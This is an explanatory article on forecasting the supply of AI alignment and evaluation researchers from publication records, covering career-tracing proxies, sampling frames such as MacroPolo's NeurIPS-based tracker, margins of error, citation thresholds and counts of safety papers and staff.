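# Tracing researchers' careers from publication records to forecast the supply of AI researchers

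## What career tracing is and what a supply forecast needs from it

Career tracing reconstructs researchers' working lives from the papers they publish. A paper normally lists its authors' names and the institution where each of them worked, so sorting one person's papers by date gives a rough career history, such as a university in one country until about 2019 and a company in another from 2021. Doing this for thousands of people gives estimates of how many researchers a country has, how many it trains and how many leave. A supply forecast projects those estimates into the future.

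The supply of researchers is unusually hard to forecast in two small fields of artificial intelligence, alignment and evaluation. Much of the work in both appears as company reports or web posts, which career tracing was not designed for. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Evaluation research measures what AI systems can do and how they behave, especially where harm could follow, such as whether a model can help someone break into a computer network. A government institute that tests models has to know whether it can recruit testers. A foundation that pays for fellowships would like to know how many researchers universities will produce without its money, and a legislature that wants outside experts to examine new models should ask who would examine them.

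### Where the method comes from

Science ministries worried about "brain drain", the permanent loss of their best scientists to other countries, well before anyone could measure it properly. Most early indicators came from surveys, which were sparse and hard to compare. In *Studying the brain drain*, Laudel (2003) tested whether the addresses in publication databases would work better. She studied a biomedical specialty concerned with angiotensin, a hormone that raises blood pressure. She combined citation data with participant lists from the Gordon conferences, which served as a marker of the elite, and then followed the elite's addresses from paper to paper. The results supported the policy makers' worry. Laudel described deciding who belonged to the specialty as the crucial difficulty. This is even harder in alignment research, because its own practitioners dispute the field's borders.

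Such studies stayed small until software could disambiguate authors, that is, decide which papers under the same or similar names belong to the same person. Scopus, a commercial database owned by the publisher Elsevier, offered ready-made author profiles that grouped papers in this way. Moed, Aisati and Plume (2013), in *Studying scientific migration in Scopus*, used these profiles to compare five countries and found the most outward migration from the United Kingdom and the least from the United States. They also compared their counts with OECD statistics and found evidence that the countries had counted their researchers in different ways. Such differences make it harder for a forecaster to check estimates against official totals.

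The number of authors studied then grew quickly. *A Bibliometric Approach to Tracking International Scientific Migration* (Moed and Halevi, 2012) covered about 100,000 authors and 17 countries. *The many faces of mobility* (Robinson-Garcia, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2018) covered nearly 16 million authors, and *Internationally mobile researchers contribute to scientific production far beyond their share* (Akbaritabar, Castro Torres and Zagheni, 2026) covered more than 19 million. The basic inference is still much the same as in 2003, that someone whose address changes from one paper to another has probably moved.

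### What a paper records and what it leaves out

For example, a paper's entry in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of some 465 million scholarly works, contains its publication date, authors, cited works and funders. According to OpenAlex's *Authorships* page, the entry also gives each author's name and affiliation as printed, their position in the byline, and the institution and country that OpenAlex matched to the affiliation. None of these fields gives an author's degree, nationality, job title or salary.

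OpenAlex also compiles a short history for each author, listing institutions and the years in which the author published papers from each. These publication years can differ considerably from the years of employment. *More Papers, Not More Output* (2026), a study of early-career researchers, reports that affiliation information in OpenAlex is often missing or incomplete, so it took country data mainly from Scopus.

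Moed and Halevi describe the proxies that career tracing relies on. Publishing an article in a given year is treated as being an active researcher that year, a first publication as the start of a career, and a change in the country of the author's workplace as migration. Each proxy is wrong for some people. For example, publication records miss the move of a researcher who publishes nothing in the new country.

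Career dates taken from publication records can be imprecise. In *Scientific mobility patterns of Indian researchers*, Siraj, Harikrishnan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAlex to reconstruct the career of the astrophysicist Nissim Kanekar. His entry for the National Centre for Radio Astrophysics in India ends on 1 February 2002, and his entry for the University of Groningen begins on 14 February 2003. Both are publication dates of papers. He may have moved at any time between them, or somewhat before the first, because papers come out months after the work they report.

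### One career in four kinds of record

The career of an invented researcher, Zhao Lan, illustrates the gaps. She studies for a bachelor's degree in Beijing from 2014 to 2018 and publishes nothing there. She starts a PhD in Pittsburgh in autumn 2018 and publishes her first paper in 2020. In September 2024, after finishing her PhD, she joins the London laboratory of an American AI company, where she evaluates models before release. Early in 2025 she publishes a last chapter of her thesis, which is her fifth paper with a Pittsburgh address. Her first paper from London appears in March 2026.

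| Stage | Publication database | CV | Professional profile | Payroll record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree, Beijing, 2014–2018 | No | Yes | Usually | No |
| PhD, Pittsburgh, before the first paper, 2018–2020 | No | Yes | Usually | Only if the university pays her as an assistant |
| PhD, Pittsburgh, from the first paper, 2020–2024 | Yes | Yes | Usually | Only if the university pays her as an assistant |
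| London job before the first London paper, September 2024–March 2026 | No; she still appears to be in Pittsburgh | Yes, if up to date | Usually, if up to date | Yes |
| London job after the first London paper | Yes | Yes, if up to date | Usually, if up to date | Yes |

The payroll record is the most exact of the four but also the narrowest, because each employer holds only its own. The London company's payroll gives the day she started there but doesn't cover Pittsburgh. A CV covers everything, if she has written one and put it online. The publication database covers about half of her adult life and places her in the wrong country for eighteen months. This error is an example of right censoring, the loss of events that have happened but are not yet in the data.

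Some gaps in publication records would remain even with more papers. Moed and Halevi compare one student who goes abroad for a master's degree and a PhD with another who takes the master's at home and goes abroad only for the PhD. If both first publish as doctoral students and then go home, their papers show the same sequence of affiliations, so no analysis of affiliations can tell them apart. Moed and Halevi recommended joining publication data to CV data, which can show where each student took the master's.

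### Stocks, flows and cohorts

A stock is the number of researchers at a date, and a flow is the number who enter, move or leave in a period. On 31 December 2025 Zhao belongs to Britain's stock of evaluation researchers. Her move in September 2024 belongs to that year's flow from the United States to Britain. Simple bookkeeping connects the two:

*stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + new entrants + arrivals from abroad − departures abroad − people who stop doing the work*

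Suppose a country begins the year with 200 evaluation researchers. Forty people enter the field, 15 arrive from abroad, 10 leave the country and 20 move to other work, so the year ends with 225. A forecaster needs to estimate each of these numbers, and publication records are better evidence for some than for others. New researchers appear in the records only when they publish their first paper, and someone who has quit looks for a long time like someone who is between papers.

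Of the terms in a supply forecast, flows between countries have the best data. *Bilateral flows and rates of international migration of scholars for 210 countries* (2024) provides a public dataset for 1998 to 2020, drawn from both Scopus and OpenAlex, and reports that the two databases' counts of scholars correlate closely for most countries. That is reassuring about clerical errors, but it can't reveal errors the databases share, such as those for people like Zhao in 2025, whom both would place in Pittsburgh.

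The size of a flow also depends on what the analyst counts as a move. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues separated migrants, who lose the affiliation with their country of origin, from travellers, who add a foreign affiliation and keep the old one. Only 3.7 per cent of the authors in their data had been mobile at all, and 72.7 per cent of those were travellers. A forecaster who counted every new foreign address as a departure would therefore greatly overstate the losses. Akbaritabar and colleagues treat a researcher's most frequent address in each year as the place of residence and count only moves that last at least a year. *More Papers, Not More Output* places each researcher in the country that appears most often in their whole publication record, which is reasonable for comparing publication habits but detects moves late. Zhao, who has five papers from Pittsburgh, would be placed in Britain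 only once she had published six from London.

A cohort is a group of researchers who started, graduated or entered a sample in the same year. Zhao belongs to the 2024 cohort of American PhD graduates. A cohort's stay rate is the share still in the country after a given number of years. The largest recent example comes from Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*. They linked American science and engineering dissertations from 1980 to 2019 to later papers, using a matching model trained on ORCID, a public registry where researchers enter their own education, jobs and publications. About 10 per cent of the graduates had left the United States within five years and about 25 per cent within 15, so the stay rates were roughly 90 and 75 per cent. Among graduates with AI-related dissertations, 20 to 30 per cent had left within 15 years.

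These rates need care in a forecast because they cover only graduates with at least five linked publications, which leaves out graduates who went straight into company work and stopped publishing. They also mix Americans with foreigners. According to Shvadron and colleagues, the 15-year leave rate in each cohort is about half the foreign share of its graduates. If every leaver were foreign, and foreigners were as common among the publishing graduates as among all graduates, only about half of the foreign graduates would still be in the country after 15 years. Some leavers are American citizens, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher, but half is a much better guide than 75 per cent for a doctoral programme that recruits mostly abroad.

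### Where a researcher comes from

Since papers don't list researchers' nationalities, analysts use an origin proxy, a stand-in for the country a researcher comes from. Zhao's origin is China if they use the country of her first degree, but the United States if they use that of her first paper.

The large studies mostly use an author's first paper to assign origin, because every author has one. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues state that this gives the country where someone probably trained as a researcher, not their country of birth or citizenship. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), an early piece from the group behind the Global AI Talent Tracker, instead looked up where a sample of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had earned their undergraduate degrees, and used their high school when it could be found. This is closer to what most people mean by origin, but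 it takes far more labour and still misclassifies a Chinese-born student who went to university in America and whose high school is unknown.

The first-paper proxy has a more serious effect on estimates of loss, because it misses researchers who emigrate between their first degree and their first paper. Siraj and colleagues began with 157,471 researchers who had published from India at some time, and report that 28 per cent of those who started their careers there, meaning they first published there, later moved abroad. That figure does not count someone who left India after a bachelor's degree and first published in America. Such a person is among the 60,162 researchers whom the study set aside as having begun abroad if they later returned and published from India, and is otherwise not in the data at all. A study of China designed the same way would not contain Zhao.

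Zhao's current country also depends partly on convention. MacroPolo assigned companies to the country of their headquarters, so it counted a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as working for an American institution. Under that rule, Zhao's job in London would count as American. This suits a comparison of American and Chinese companies, but a British ministry counting the evaluators who work within reach of its institutions would have to assign her by her office address.

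### Supply, headcount and demand

"The number of researchers" can mean supply (the people able to do the work), headcount (the people employers pay to do it) or demand (the posts employers want to fill). These can move in different directions.

Suppose that 300 people in a country could do competent evaluation research. Employers have money for 220 posts and have filled 180, leaving 40 vacancies. The other 120 capable people are doing something else, perhaps because product engineering pays better or because the vacancies are in a city where they do not want to live. If universities train another 50 people, supply rises to 350, but headcount rises only by the number employers hire. If a large funder withdraws and 60 of the filled posts disappear, headcount drops to 120 while supply stays the same.

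Publication data measure none of these exactly. Zhao is part of the British headcount for her first eighteen months in London, but no paper shows it. A student who writes one good evaluation paper and then joins a trading firm remains in the database and arguably in the supply, but no longer in the headcount. Four people who each spend a quarter of their working time on alignment count as four authors but only one full-time equivalent (FTE), a measure that adds up shares of working time.

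Employment records, where they exist, give a closer headcount than publication records. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) uses yearly rosters of professors at American research universities, with rank and degree year, and matches 310,303 of them to OpenAlex. The rosters include professors even in years when they publish nothing. But the study covers only tenure-system posts from 2011 to 2020, so it leaves out doctoral students, staff on short contracts and everyone in company laboratories. Much of the evaluation workforce would fall into those groups.

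Neither kind of record measures demand. Shvadron and colleagues note that American science leaders have complained for about eighty years of a shortage of scientists relative to national needs. A stay rate of 75 per cent can't settle whether they were right, because a shortage depends on demand as well as supply, and the rate doesn't measure how many scientists the country's employers wanted. In alignment and evaluation, demand can also change much faster than supply. A new government institute may advertise dozens of posts in its first year, while a student who starts a doctorate that year will take five or six years to finish. To predict hiring as well as supply, a forecaster has to add job advertisements, budgets and surveys of employers to the career data.

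## Choosing which researchers to trace

A sampling frame is the list of researchers from which an analyst chooses whom to trace. Anyone missing from it is missing from every later estimate. The right frame depends on the purpose of the forecast. For example, a ministry worried about losing its best theorists needs a different list from an institute that wants to hire forty competent testers.

The table compares five possible frames. Its last column shows whether each would contain Zhao Lan, the invented evaluator, at the end of 2025, before her first London paper.

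| Sampling frame | Whom it leaves out | Zhao at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at one selective conference | Researchers who submit elsewhere, fail to get in or don't publish | Included only if she had a paper there in the sampled year |
| All authors in a field | Researchers who don't publish, and anyone who enters after the analyst draws the list | Included, but placed in Pittsburgh |
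| The most cited authors | Newcomers and most people in small fields | Almost certainly missing |
| Authors of one company's papers | Staff whose work stays internal, and everyone at other employers | Missing until March 2026 |
| Graduates of listed PhD programmes | People who trained elsewhere or have no doctorate | Included if her programme is on the list |

In practice, analysts trim the list of all authors. Siraj and colleagues kept only researchers with 10 to 200 papers, to filter out anomalous cases. The upper limit sensibly guards against merge errors, in which a database combines several people in one author record. The lower limit would exclude Zhao, who has five papers, along with most people who took up research recently. These newcomers may be a large part of the workforce in a young field.

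Researchers also move between fields. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) tracked changes in authors' research topics across computer science. The majority of the 15 most common moves ended in AI, and only three began there. AI had a net gain of 213 moves from computer networking alone. An analyst who listed AI authors once and followed only them for years would miss these arrivals and underestimate the field's growth. Updating the list every year would include them, but the analyst must then separate new researchers from those who have changed fields, because a country can gain researchers from other fields much faster than it can train new ones.

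PhD lists, such as the American dissertations that Shvadron and colleagues used, are useful because they record people at a known starting point, whether or not they later publish. But an American list leaves out someone who earned a doctorate at Tsinghua University in Beijing and then joined a laboratory in California, as well as an engineer who joined straight after a bachelor's degree.

Analysts can also choose researchers from employers' staff lists, but they still have to decide how to treat people who drop off them. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* recorded 12,207 moves by 11,535 professors, counting a move only when a professor had no employer in common between one year and the next. It excluded exits from academia, so a professor who left for an AI company does not count as having moved, although such departures are among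 the moves a forecaster of AI researchers most needs to count.

Researchers can be chosen from the author lists of one company's papers, as analysts have done for the Chinese company DeepSeek. These people are at least known to have worked on particular systems. But companies differ in whom they credit. One may name everybody who helped with a model and another only the core team, so the length of an author list is a poor guide to the size of a laboratory.

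### How the Global AI Talent Tracker drew its sample

The best-known study of where AI researchers come from and work, MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, selects researchers through a conference, NeurIPS. *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* says the Tracker is meant to cover the researchers most likely to make breakthroughs. MacroPolo acknowledges a debate over whether countries should instead cultivate a larger workforce of less specialised engineers, but takes no side. It chose NeurIPS because the conference is popular, selective and focused on neural networks and deep learning.

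MacroPolo started with the papers NeurIPS accepted, which were 1,428 of 6,614 submissions in 2019 and 2,671 of 10,411 in 2022. (A table in the methodology gives 2,761 for 2022, but this is probably a slip, since the text and Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2022 Statistics* both give 2,671.) Looking up every author by hand would have been impractical, so MacroPolo drew a random sample of 175 papers from 2019 and 186 from 2022. It took every author on each sampled paper, 675 people in 2019 and 867 in 2022, and searched LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources for their degrees and jobs.

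MacroPolo treated papers chosen for oral presentation separately. There were few enough that it could look up every author, 955 people on 190 papers in 2022. It gives this group a margin of error of zero, which is correct for that year's oral presenters. But MacroPolo also uses them as a proxy for the "most elite" AI researchers in general, and counting every presenter doesn't measure how good that proxy is.

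MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) labels its two groups "top ~20%" and "top ~2%". Both percentages are based on the share of papers submitted to NeurIPS that were accepted. They are not shares of the world's AI researchers, because the calculation leaves out anyone who never submits to NeurIPS.

The share of submissions behind the 2 per cent label also changed between editions. Oral presentations made up 0.5 per cent of submissions in 2019, according to the methodology, and 1.8 per cent (190 of 10,411) in 2022. The conference had expanded the category. The NeurIPS (2022) fact sheet lists 55 orals in 2021 and 184 in the main programme in 2022. Any difference between the 2019 and 2022 elites therefore reflects both a change in who does the best work and a change in how many papers the organisers chose for oral presentation.

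Sampling by paper also favours prolific authors, many of whom probably head large laboratories. MacroPolo drew about 7 per cent of the 2022 papers, so an author with one paper had a 7 per cent chance of entering the sample, while an author with ten had a chance of about 51 per cent. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2022 Venue Overview*, which covers another leading machine learning conference, lists eight names with between seven and ten papers each, though some of these names may be shared by several people. An analyst can correct for this bias by giving less weight to authors with more accepted papers. MacroPolo's methodology does not describe any such weighting.

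Any sample of conference authors is also hard to forecast from because it isn't a cohort. In MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), the share of foreign graduates who stayed in the United States is an average over recent graduates, people in mid-career and veterans. Everyone in the sample was still publishing at NeurIPS, so this stay rate, like the one from Shvadron and colleagues, misses graduates who stopped writing papers, and the rate could be too high or too low depending on where they went.

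### The margin of error when papers are the sample

MacroPolo states a margin of error of 7 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. If it drew many samples in the same way, about 95 in 100 would give a share within 7 points of the true share among all the conference's authors. For a sample of 867 people this is surprisingly wide. The usual formula, which *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* gives in a form suited to grouped samples, is:

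*d = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) × DEFF / n)*

Here *d* is the margin of error, *p* is the share to be estimated, *n* is the number of people and DEFF is the design effect, a correction for sampling people in groups. Analysts usually set *p* to 0.5, which gives the widest margin. If the 867 authors were independent of one another, DEFF would be 1 and the margin would be 1.96 × √(0.25 / 867), or 3.3 percentage points.

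They are not independent, because they came in groups of co-authors. If one author of a paper works in Beijing, the next one probably does too, and finding this out adds little information. The design effect measures the loss:

*DEFF = 1 + ρ(m − 1)*

The average group size, *m*, is 867 / 186, or 4.66 authors per paper. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures how much members of a group resemble each other. It is 0 when co-authors are no more alike than strangers, and 1 when everyone on a paper gives the same answer, in which case the sample holds only as much information as 186 people chosen separately.

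| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent authors | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 867 | 3.3 points |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 413 | 4.8 points |
| 1 | 4.7 | 186 | 7.2 points |

MacroPolo doesn't show how it calculated its 7-point margin, but the bottom row is very close. A small correction for having sampled a noticeable share of all the papers brings the margin down to 6.9 points, which is closer still. The same calculation for the 175 papers from 2019 also gives 6.9. A 7-point margin requires about 173 papers for 2019 and 183 for 2022, just under the numbers MacroPolo drew, so it probably chose its sample sizes by treating each paper as one observation.

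That choice is probably too cautious for many questions. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a guide to experiments on groups of students, most intraclass correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, although the range is very wide. Co-authors choose each other and often share a laboratory, so their current countries should be more strongly correlated than that. The countries where they took their first degrees may be less so. Anyone with the data can estimate *ρ* and report a margin for each question separately.

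One complication pushes the other way. Some papers have two authors and others twenty, and large groups waste more of the sample. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a version of the design effect for unequal groups:

*DEFF = 1 + ((CV² + 1) × m − 1) × ρ*

CV is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their average. If it were 0.6, the standard deviation would be about 2.8 authors, and with *ρ* at 0.3 the margin would rise from 4.8 points to 5.4.

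Margins of error also widen when an analyst compares editions or looks at part of a sample. If two shares each have a margin of 7 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 10, so a change of 5 points between 2019 and 2022 is too small to show a trend. MacroPolo mentions a marginal loss of confidence and a larger margin of error for subgroups, such as foreign students who found jobs in America. The loss may be greater than that, because a subgroup of 60 authors would have a margin of nearly 13 points even if all 60 were independent.

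MacroPolo reported its margins of error more openly in its earlier work. Its study of NeurIPS 2018 found that 78 per cent of the Chinese researchers who had left American graduate schools (11 of 14) were working for American institutions, with a margin of error of 22 points. *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* (2019) covered ten years of the conference, and its margins grew as the groups got smaller. The margin was 10 per cent for the estimate of authors educated in China, 19 per cent for the number of them working abroad, and 23 per cent for the number working in the United States. A supply forecast consists largely of estimates for small subgroups like these.

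### Selection by acceptance or by citations

The main alternative to using conference acceptance to find leading researchers is to choose those whose papers other researchers cite most. MacroPolo rejected citations because they often measure something other than quality. Survey papers collect many citations because they are convenient to cite, and other papers do because they are the only ones on a narrow topic. Groups of authors can agree to cite each other, and researchers in one country may overlook good work from another. At a selective conference, reviewers judge each paper, usually without knowing who wrote it.

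Still, there is a good case for using citations. They reflect what many other researchers found useful, whereas reviewers judge a paper before anyone has used it. Citations can also identify researchers whom the Tracker would miss because their important papers appeared in a journal or at a computer vision conference. And reviewing is less reliable than it may look. After surveying authors about the reviews of their own papers, NeurIPS organisers called the assessment of paper quality "an extremely noisy process", noting that co-authors disagreed about the merits of their joint work and that separate committees had disagreed about the same submissions.

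This noise affects small counts more than large ones. If luck decides many borderline cases but is unrelated to nationality, it mostly averages out in a country's share of several hundred authors. But an institution with three papers at the conference could easily have had one or five.

Raw citation counts are biased, most of all toward older papers. A 2019 paper that gains 20 citations a year has about 140 by 2026, while a 2025 paper that gains 60 a year has about 60. A threshold of 100 would select researchers from the older paper only, although the newer one gains three times as many citations a year. Raw counts also favor large fields, which have more people who might cite a paper, so their best-known work reaches totals that nothing in a small field can match. Alignment is a small field, so a list of the most cited AI authors will contain few alignment researchers, however good they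 are.

*Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* used field-weighted citation impact, which reduces both problems. This measure divides a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same age, type and field, so a score of 1 is average. But the correction is unreliable for papers published in the last year or so, because the average is so low that two or three citations can make a paper look outstanding. It also depends on how finely the database divides its fields. If the database files alignment papers under artificial intelligence as a whole, they are still compared with papers on language models and image recognition.

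The choice of threshold can reverse a comparison between countries. *AI研究格局巨變* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, describes an analysis of the 2026 ICLR, another leading AI conference. In that analysis, mainland China had 43.7 per cent of accepted papers and the United States 31.9 per cent, but the United States led among oral presentations by about 40 per cent to 30.

MacroPolo observed that citation studies tend to credit China with a larger share of AI research, particularly when the threshold is low. Recent figures don't fit the point about thresholds. Chinese researchers received 20.6 per cent of AI citations, against 12.6 per cent for American researchers, according to The Next Web (2026), while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits China with 41 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021. The two figures may treat international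 papers differently, so the gap between them is uncertain. A forecaster who wants to describe "top researchers" should at least repeat the estimate at two or three thresholds and check whether the result changes.

### Sharing out credit for joint papers

Some of these comparisons also depend on how the analyst assigns credit for a paper whose authors work in different places. MacroPolo ranks institutions by fractional counting, which splits one point equally among a paper's authors. If a paper's two authors are at Tsinghua and Stanford, each university receives 0.5. Under whole counting, each would receive 1, so the paper would add 2 to the total.

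Whole counting can inflate totals considerably. BestHub's *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026* reports 222 oral papers for American institutions, 158 for Chinese ones, 85 for Europe and 84 for other regions. These add up to 549, but ICLR (2026) lists only 224 oral presentations. If each paper counted once per region, 222 of the 224 would have an author at an American institution, which is hardly believable. More likely, each paper counted once per institution, so one by authors at Stanford and MIT counted twice for the United States. The 40 per cent American share of orals is therefore probably a share of institutional credits, which favours countries whose institutions often work together.

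Fractional counting is fairer for ranking institutions but unsuitable for counting people. If Zhao were one of 40 authors of a company report, her share of the credit would be 0.025, but a supply forecast should still count her as one full-time evaluator.

### When publishing habits change

A conference frame is useful for tracking countries over time only if researchers' reasons for submitting stay roughly the same. Those reasons changed abruptly in 2026. On 23 March, NeurIPS published a handbook that linked to a broad list of entities under American sanctions and said it could not accept papers from them. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026) reported that the China Computer Federation called on researchers to boycott the conference and threatened to remove it from the federation's list of recommended venues. The China Association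 for Science and Technology stopped funding travel to NeurIPS. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026) reported that the association would also stop counting NeurIPS papers as qualifying outputs for its funding programmes.

NeurIPS apologised and reversed the policy within four days, but the association kept to its decision on papers accepted in 2026. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) quotes a Chinese scientist who had helped run the conference's reviewing in earlier years as saying that many of his peers had decided not to submit. The year before, China had overtaken the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS. If China's share falls in 2026, a Tracker built on that conference could show a loss of Chinese researchers even if nobody had moved or stopped working. An analyst could check whether the same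 people appeared at ICLR or Chinese conferences instead.

The conference's growth can mislead in the opposite direction. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions. That is nearly twice the number accepted in 2022, at almost the same acceptance rate. The number of top researchers probably did not double in those three years. A sample of conference authors is therefore better for estimating shares, such as the proportion who trained in India, than for estimating the total number of top researchers.

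Company secrecy is harder to correct for. Companies produced over 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, dataset sizes or training duration of several of their largest systems. This suggests that a growing part of the most advanced work is never published, but it doesn't measure how many researchers are missing from the record, because a company can withhold those details and still publish other research. MacroPolo conceded in 2019 that one conference was "necessarily incomplete" and proposed adding citation counts, other conferences and machine learning contests, but these would still miss an evaluator whose reports only her employer reads.

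## Identifying alignment and evaluation researchers

Nobody keeps a register of alignment and evaluation researchers, so an analyst has to decide who counts as one before tracing their careers. Few counts separate the two groups. Most cover "AI safety", a wider label that also includes interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its answers), defences against misuse and sometimes policy. Estimates of the field's output range from about 2,000 papers since 2019 to more than 50,000, depending on the definition and where the analyst looks.

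### Four ways to draw the border

The simplest way to identify these researchers is to search titles and abstracts for keywords. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 114 safety terms, such as "loss of control", and 102 terms from AI ethics. Keyword searches also return papers that use the same words for something else. "Alignment" can mean lining up two images, as Silva and Oduro (2026) point out in *Whose Safety?*, and "autonomous systems", one of Roytburg and Miller's safety terms, would match a paper on steering drones. Roytburg and Miller therefore had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers, 2,874 of them with safety terms only. But checking the matches can't recover a paper that used none of the terms, and the vocabulary changes quickly. Few people writing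 a list in 2020 would have thought to include "jailbreak", now the usual word for a prompt that gets a chatbot to break its rules.

Citation searches depend less on vocabulary. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, describes a search that began with about 350 known safety papers and collected the roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them. Claude, Anthropic's language model, judged about 3,000 of those to be safety papers. Citation searches pick up papers outside the field because a paper on making chatbots more helpful, for example, may cite much of the same work. This search also favours the topics of the first 350 papers, as the post acknowledges, and misses people who work on similar problems but cite a different literature.

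A related method uses software to group papers that cite each other heavily into clusters, and an analyst then picks the clusters that look relevant. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, used this method in *The state of global AI safety research*. Choosing whole clusters includes their irrelevant papers and misses safety papers in other clusters. Alignment papers are also unlikely to form a single cluster. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) describes a survey by Kirchner and colleagues that found five clusters in the alignment literature, including one for theory and one for governance.

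A language model can instead read every abstract and apply a written definition. It can usually tell image alignment from value alignment, but it may include papers that mention safety only to justify other work, and it misses papers whose abstracts don't mention safety. Silva and Oduro tried to exclude papers that mention safety only in passing by classifying 69,290 conference papers in two stages. The first stage kept 3,172 possible safety papers, and the second, which asked how central safety was to each, kept 2,182. When a model from another company repeated the work on samples, the two models agreed closely on whether a paper concerned safety or ethics at all (Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on whether that concern was central (0.46). The second figure is low partly because most papers passed the second stage.

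The last method starts from organisations' staff lists. It can find evaluators who never publish, so it is the only one of the four that might have found Zhao Lan at the end of 2025, if her company named its evaluation team. But it may include managers and people who work on other topics, and it misses everyone at an organisation the analyst has not thought of.

The definition of safety research matters at least as much as the method used to identify researchers. ETO's definition is deliberately broad, and much too broad for a forecast of alignment researchers. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety*, safety research is research meant to make AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. That covers robustness, explainability and unwanted bias, but usually not research agendas or public policy. An engineer who tests whether a car's camera can read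 road signs in snow would count, while someone who writes an agenda for alignment research probably would not. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, likewise found that a significant portion of the safety literature concerns safe reinforcement learning, which is about systems that learn by trial and error without doing damage. The ten companies with the most safety articles in ETO's data include Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

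### The 2026 count of conference papers

The most useful yearly series comes from *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), which covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to mid-2026. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash classified each paper by its title and abstract as AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to it. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent, as AI safety.

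| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety papers per 1,000 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 3 |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 7 |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 7 |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 10 |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 15 |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 42 |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 61 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 83 |

Silva and Oduro found a similarly steep rise at ten conferences, from 160 safety papers in 2023 to 1,282 in 2025. The two counts aren't fully independent, because both used DeepSeek models and put papers on the reliability of ordinary AI systems in a separate class.

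Interpretability is the largest subfield, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Only 55 papers in eight years were about dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Silva and Oduro found 11 such papers, but they put another 91 under evaluations of harm and trustworthiness and 13 under auditing. Their data therefore contain 11 evaluation papers under a narrow definition and 115 under a broad one, and a forecaster has to decide whether a researcher who measures how often a chatbot produces insults belongs to the same workforce as one who tests its knowledge of pathogens.

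A second pass through the full texts checked each paper's first page and acknowledgements for safety organisations, training programmes and funders. The results again depend on how credit is assigned. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 safety papers but, by the post's count, led only 42.

The post acknowledges that its list of organisations is incomplete and that the search probably missed about 10 per cent of affiliations. It also notes that the boundary between safety and neighbouring fields is unclear, and that the classifier did not assess whether a paper bears on the most extreme risks. Most important for a supply forecast, the count leaves out rejected papers, workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which make up much of the field's work. The post recommends reading the series as evidence of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning, rather than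 as a measure of the whole field.

### McAleese's count of staff

The best-known headcount is McAleese's (2022) *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*. He listed the organisations he knew of and estimated how many researchers each had, using staff pages, LinkedIn, publications and answers from employees. He arrived at 277 technical researchers (range 99 to 558) and 86 non-technical ones, who work on subjects such as policy and governance, and rounded these to 300 and 100. In 2025 he raised the estimates to about 600 and 500 full-time equivalents, as he notes in a comment on the forum thread *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*.

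For the update, McAleese used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, to find organisations, then visited their websites. The technical list had 70 entries and the non-technical list had 45. He looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn presence and output, and made what he called an intuitive guess at how many people worked on safety full-time.

Commenters disputed both the total and individual entries. One from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, thought his group had about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, but McAleese had listed 10. He also objected that the total counted people at safety organisations and left out many Chinese groups and academics who do the same work under another name. Another commenter reported that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, against 30 on the list. Other errors made the count too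 high. Apart Research, a small non-profit, appeared twice, and a researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on relevant topics. McAleese accepted several of these points and corrected the duplicate.

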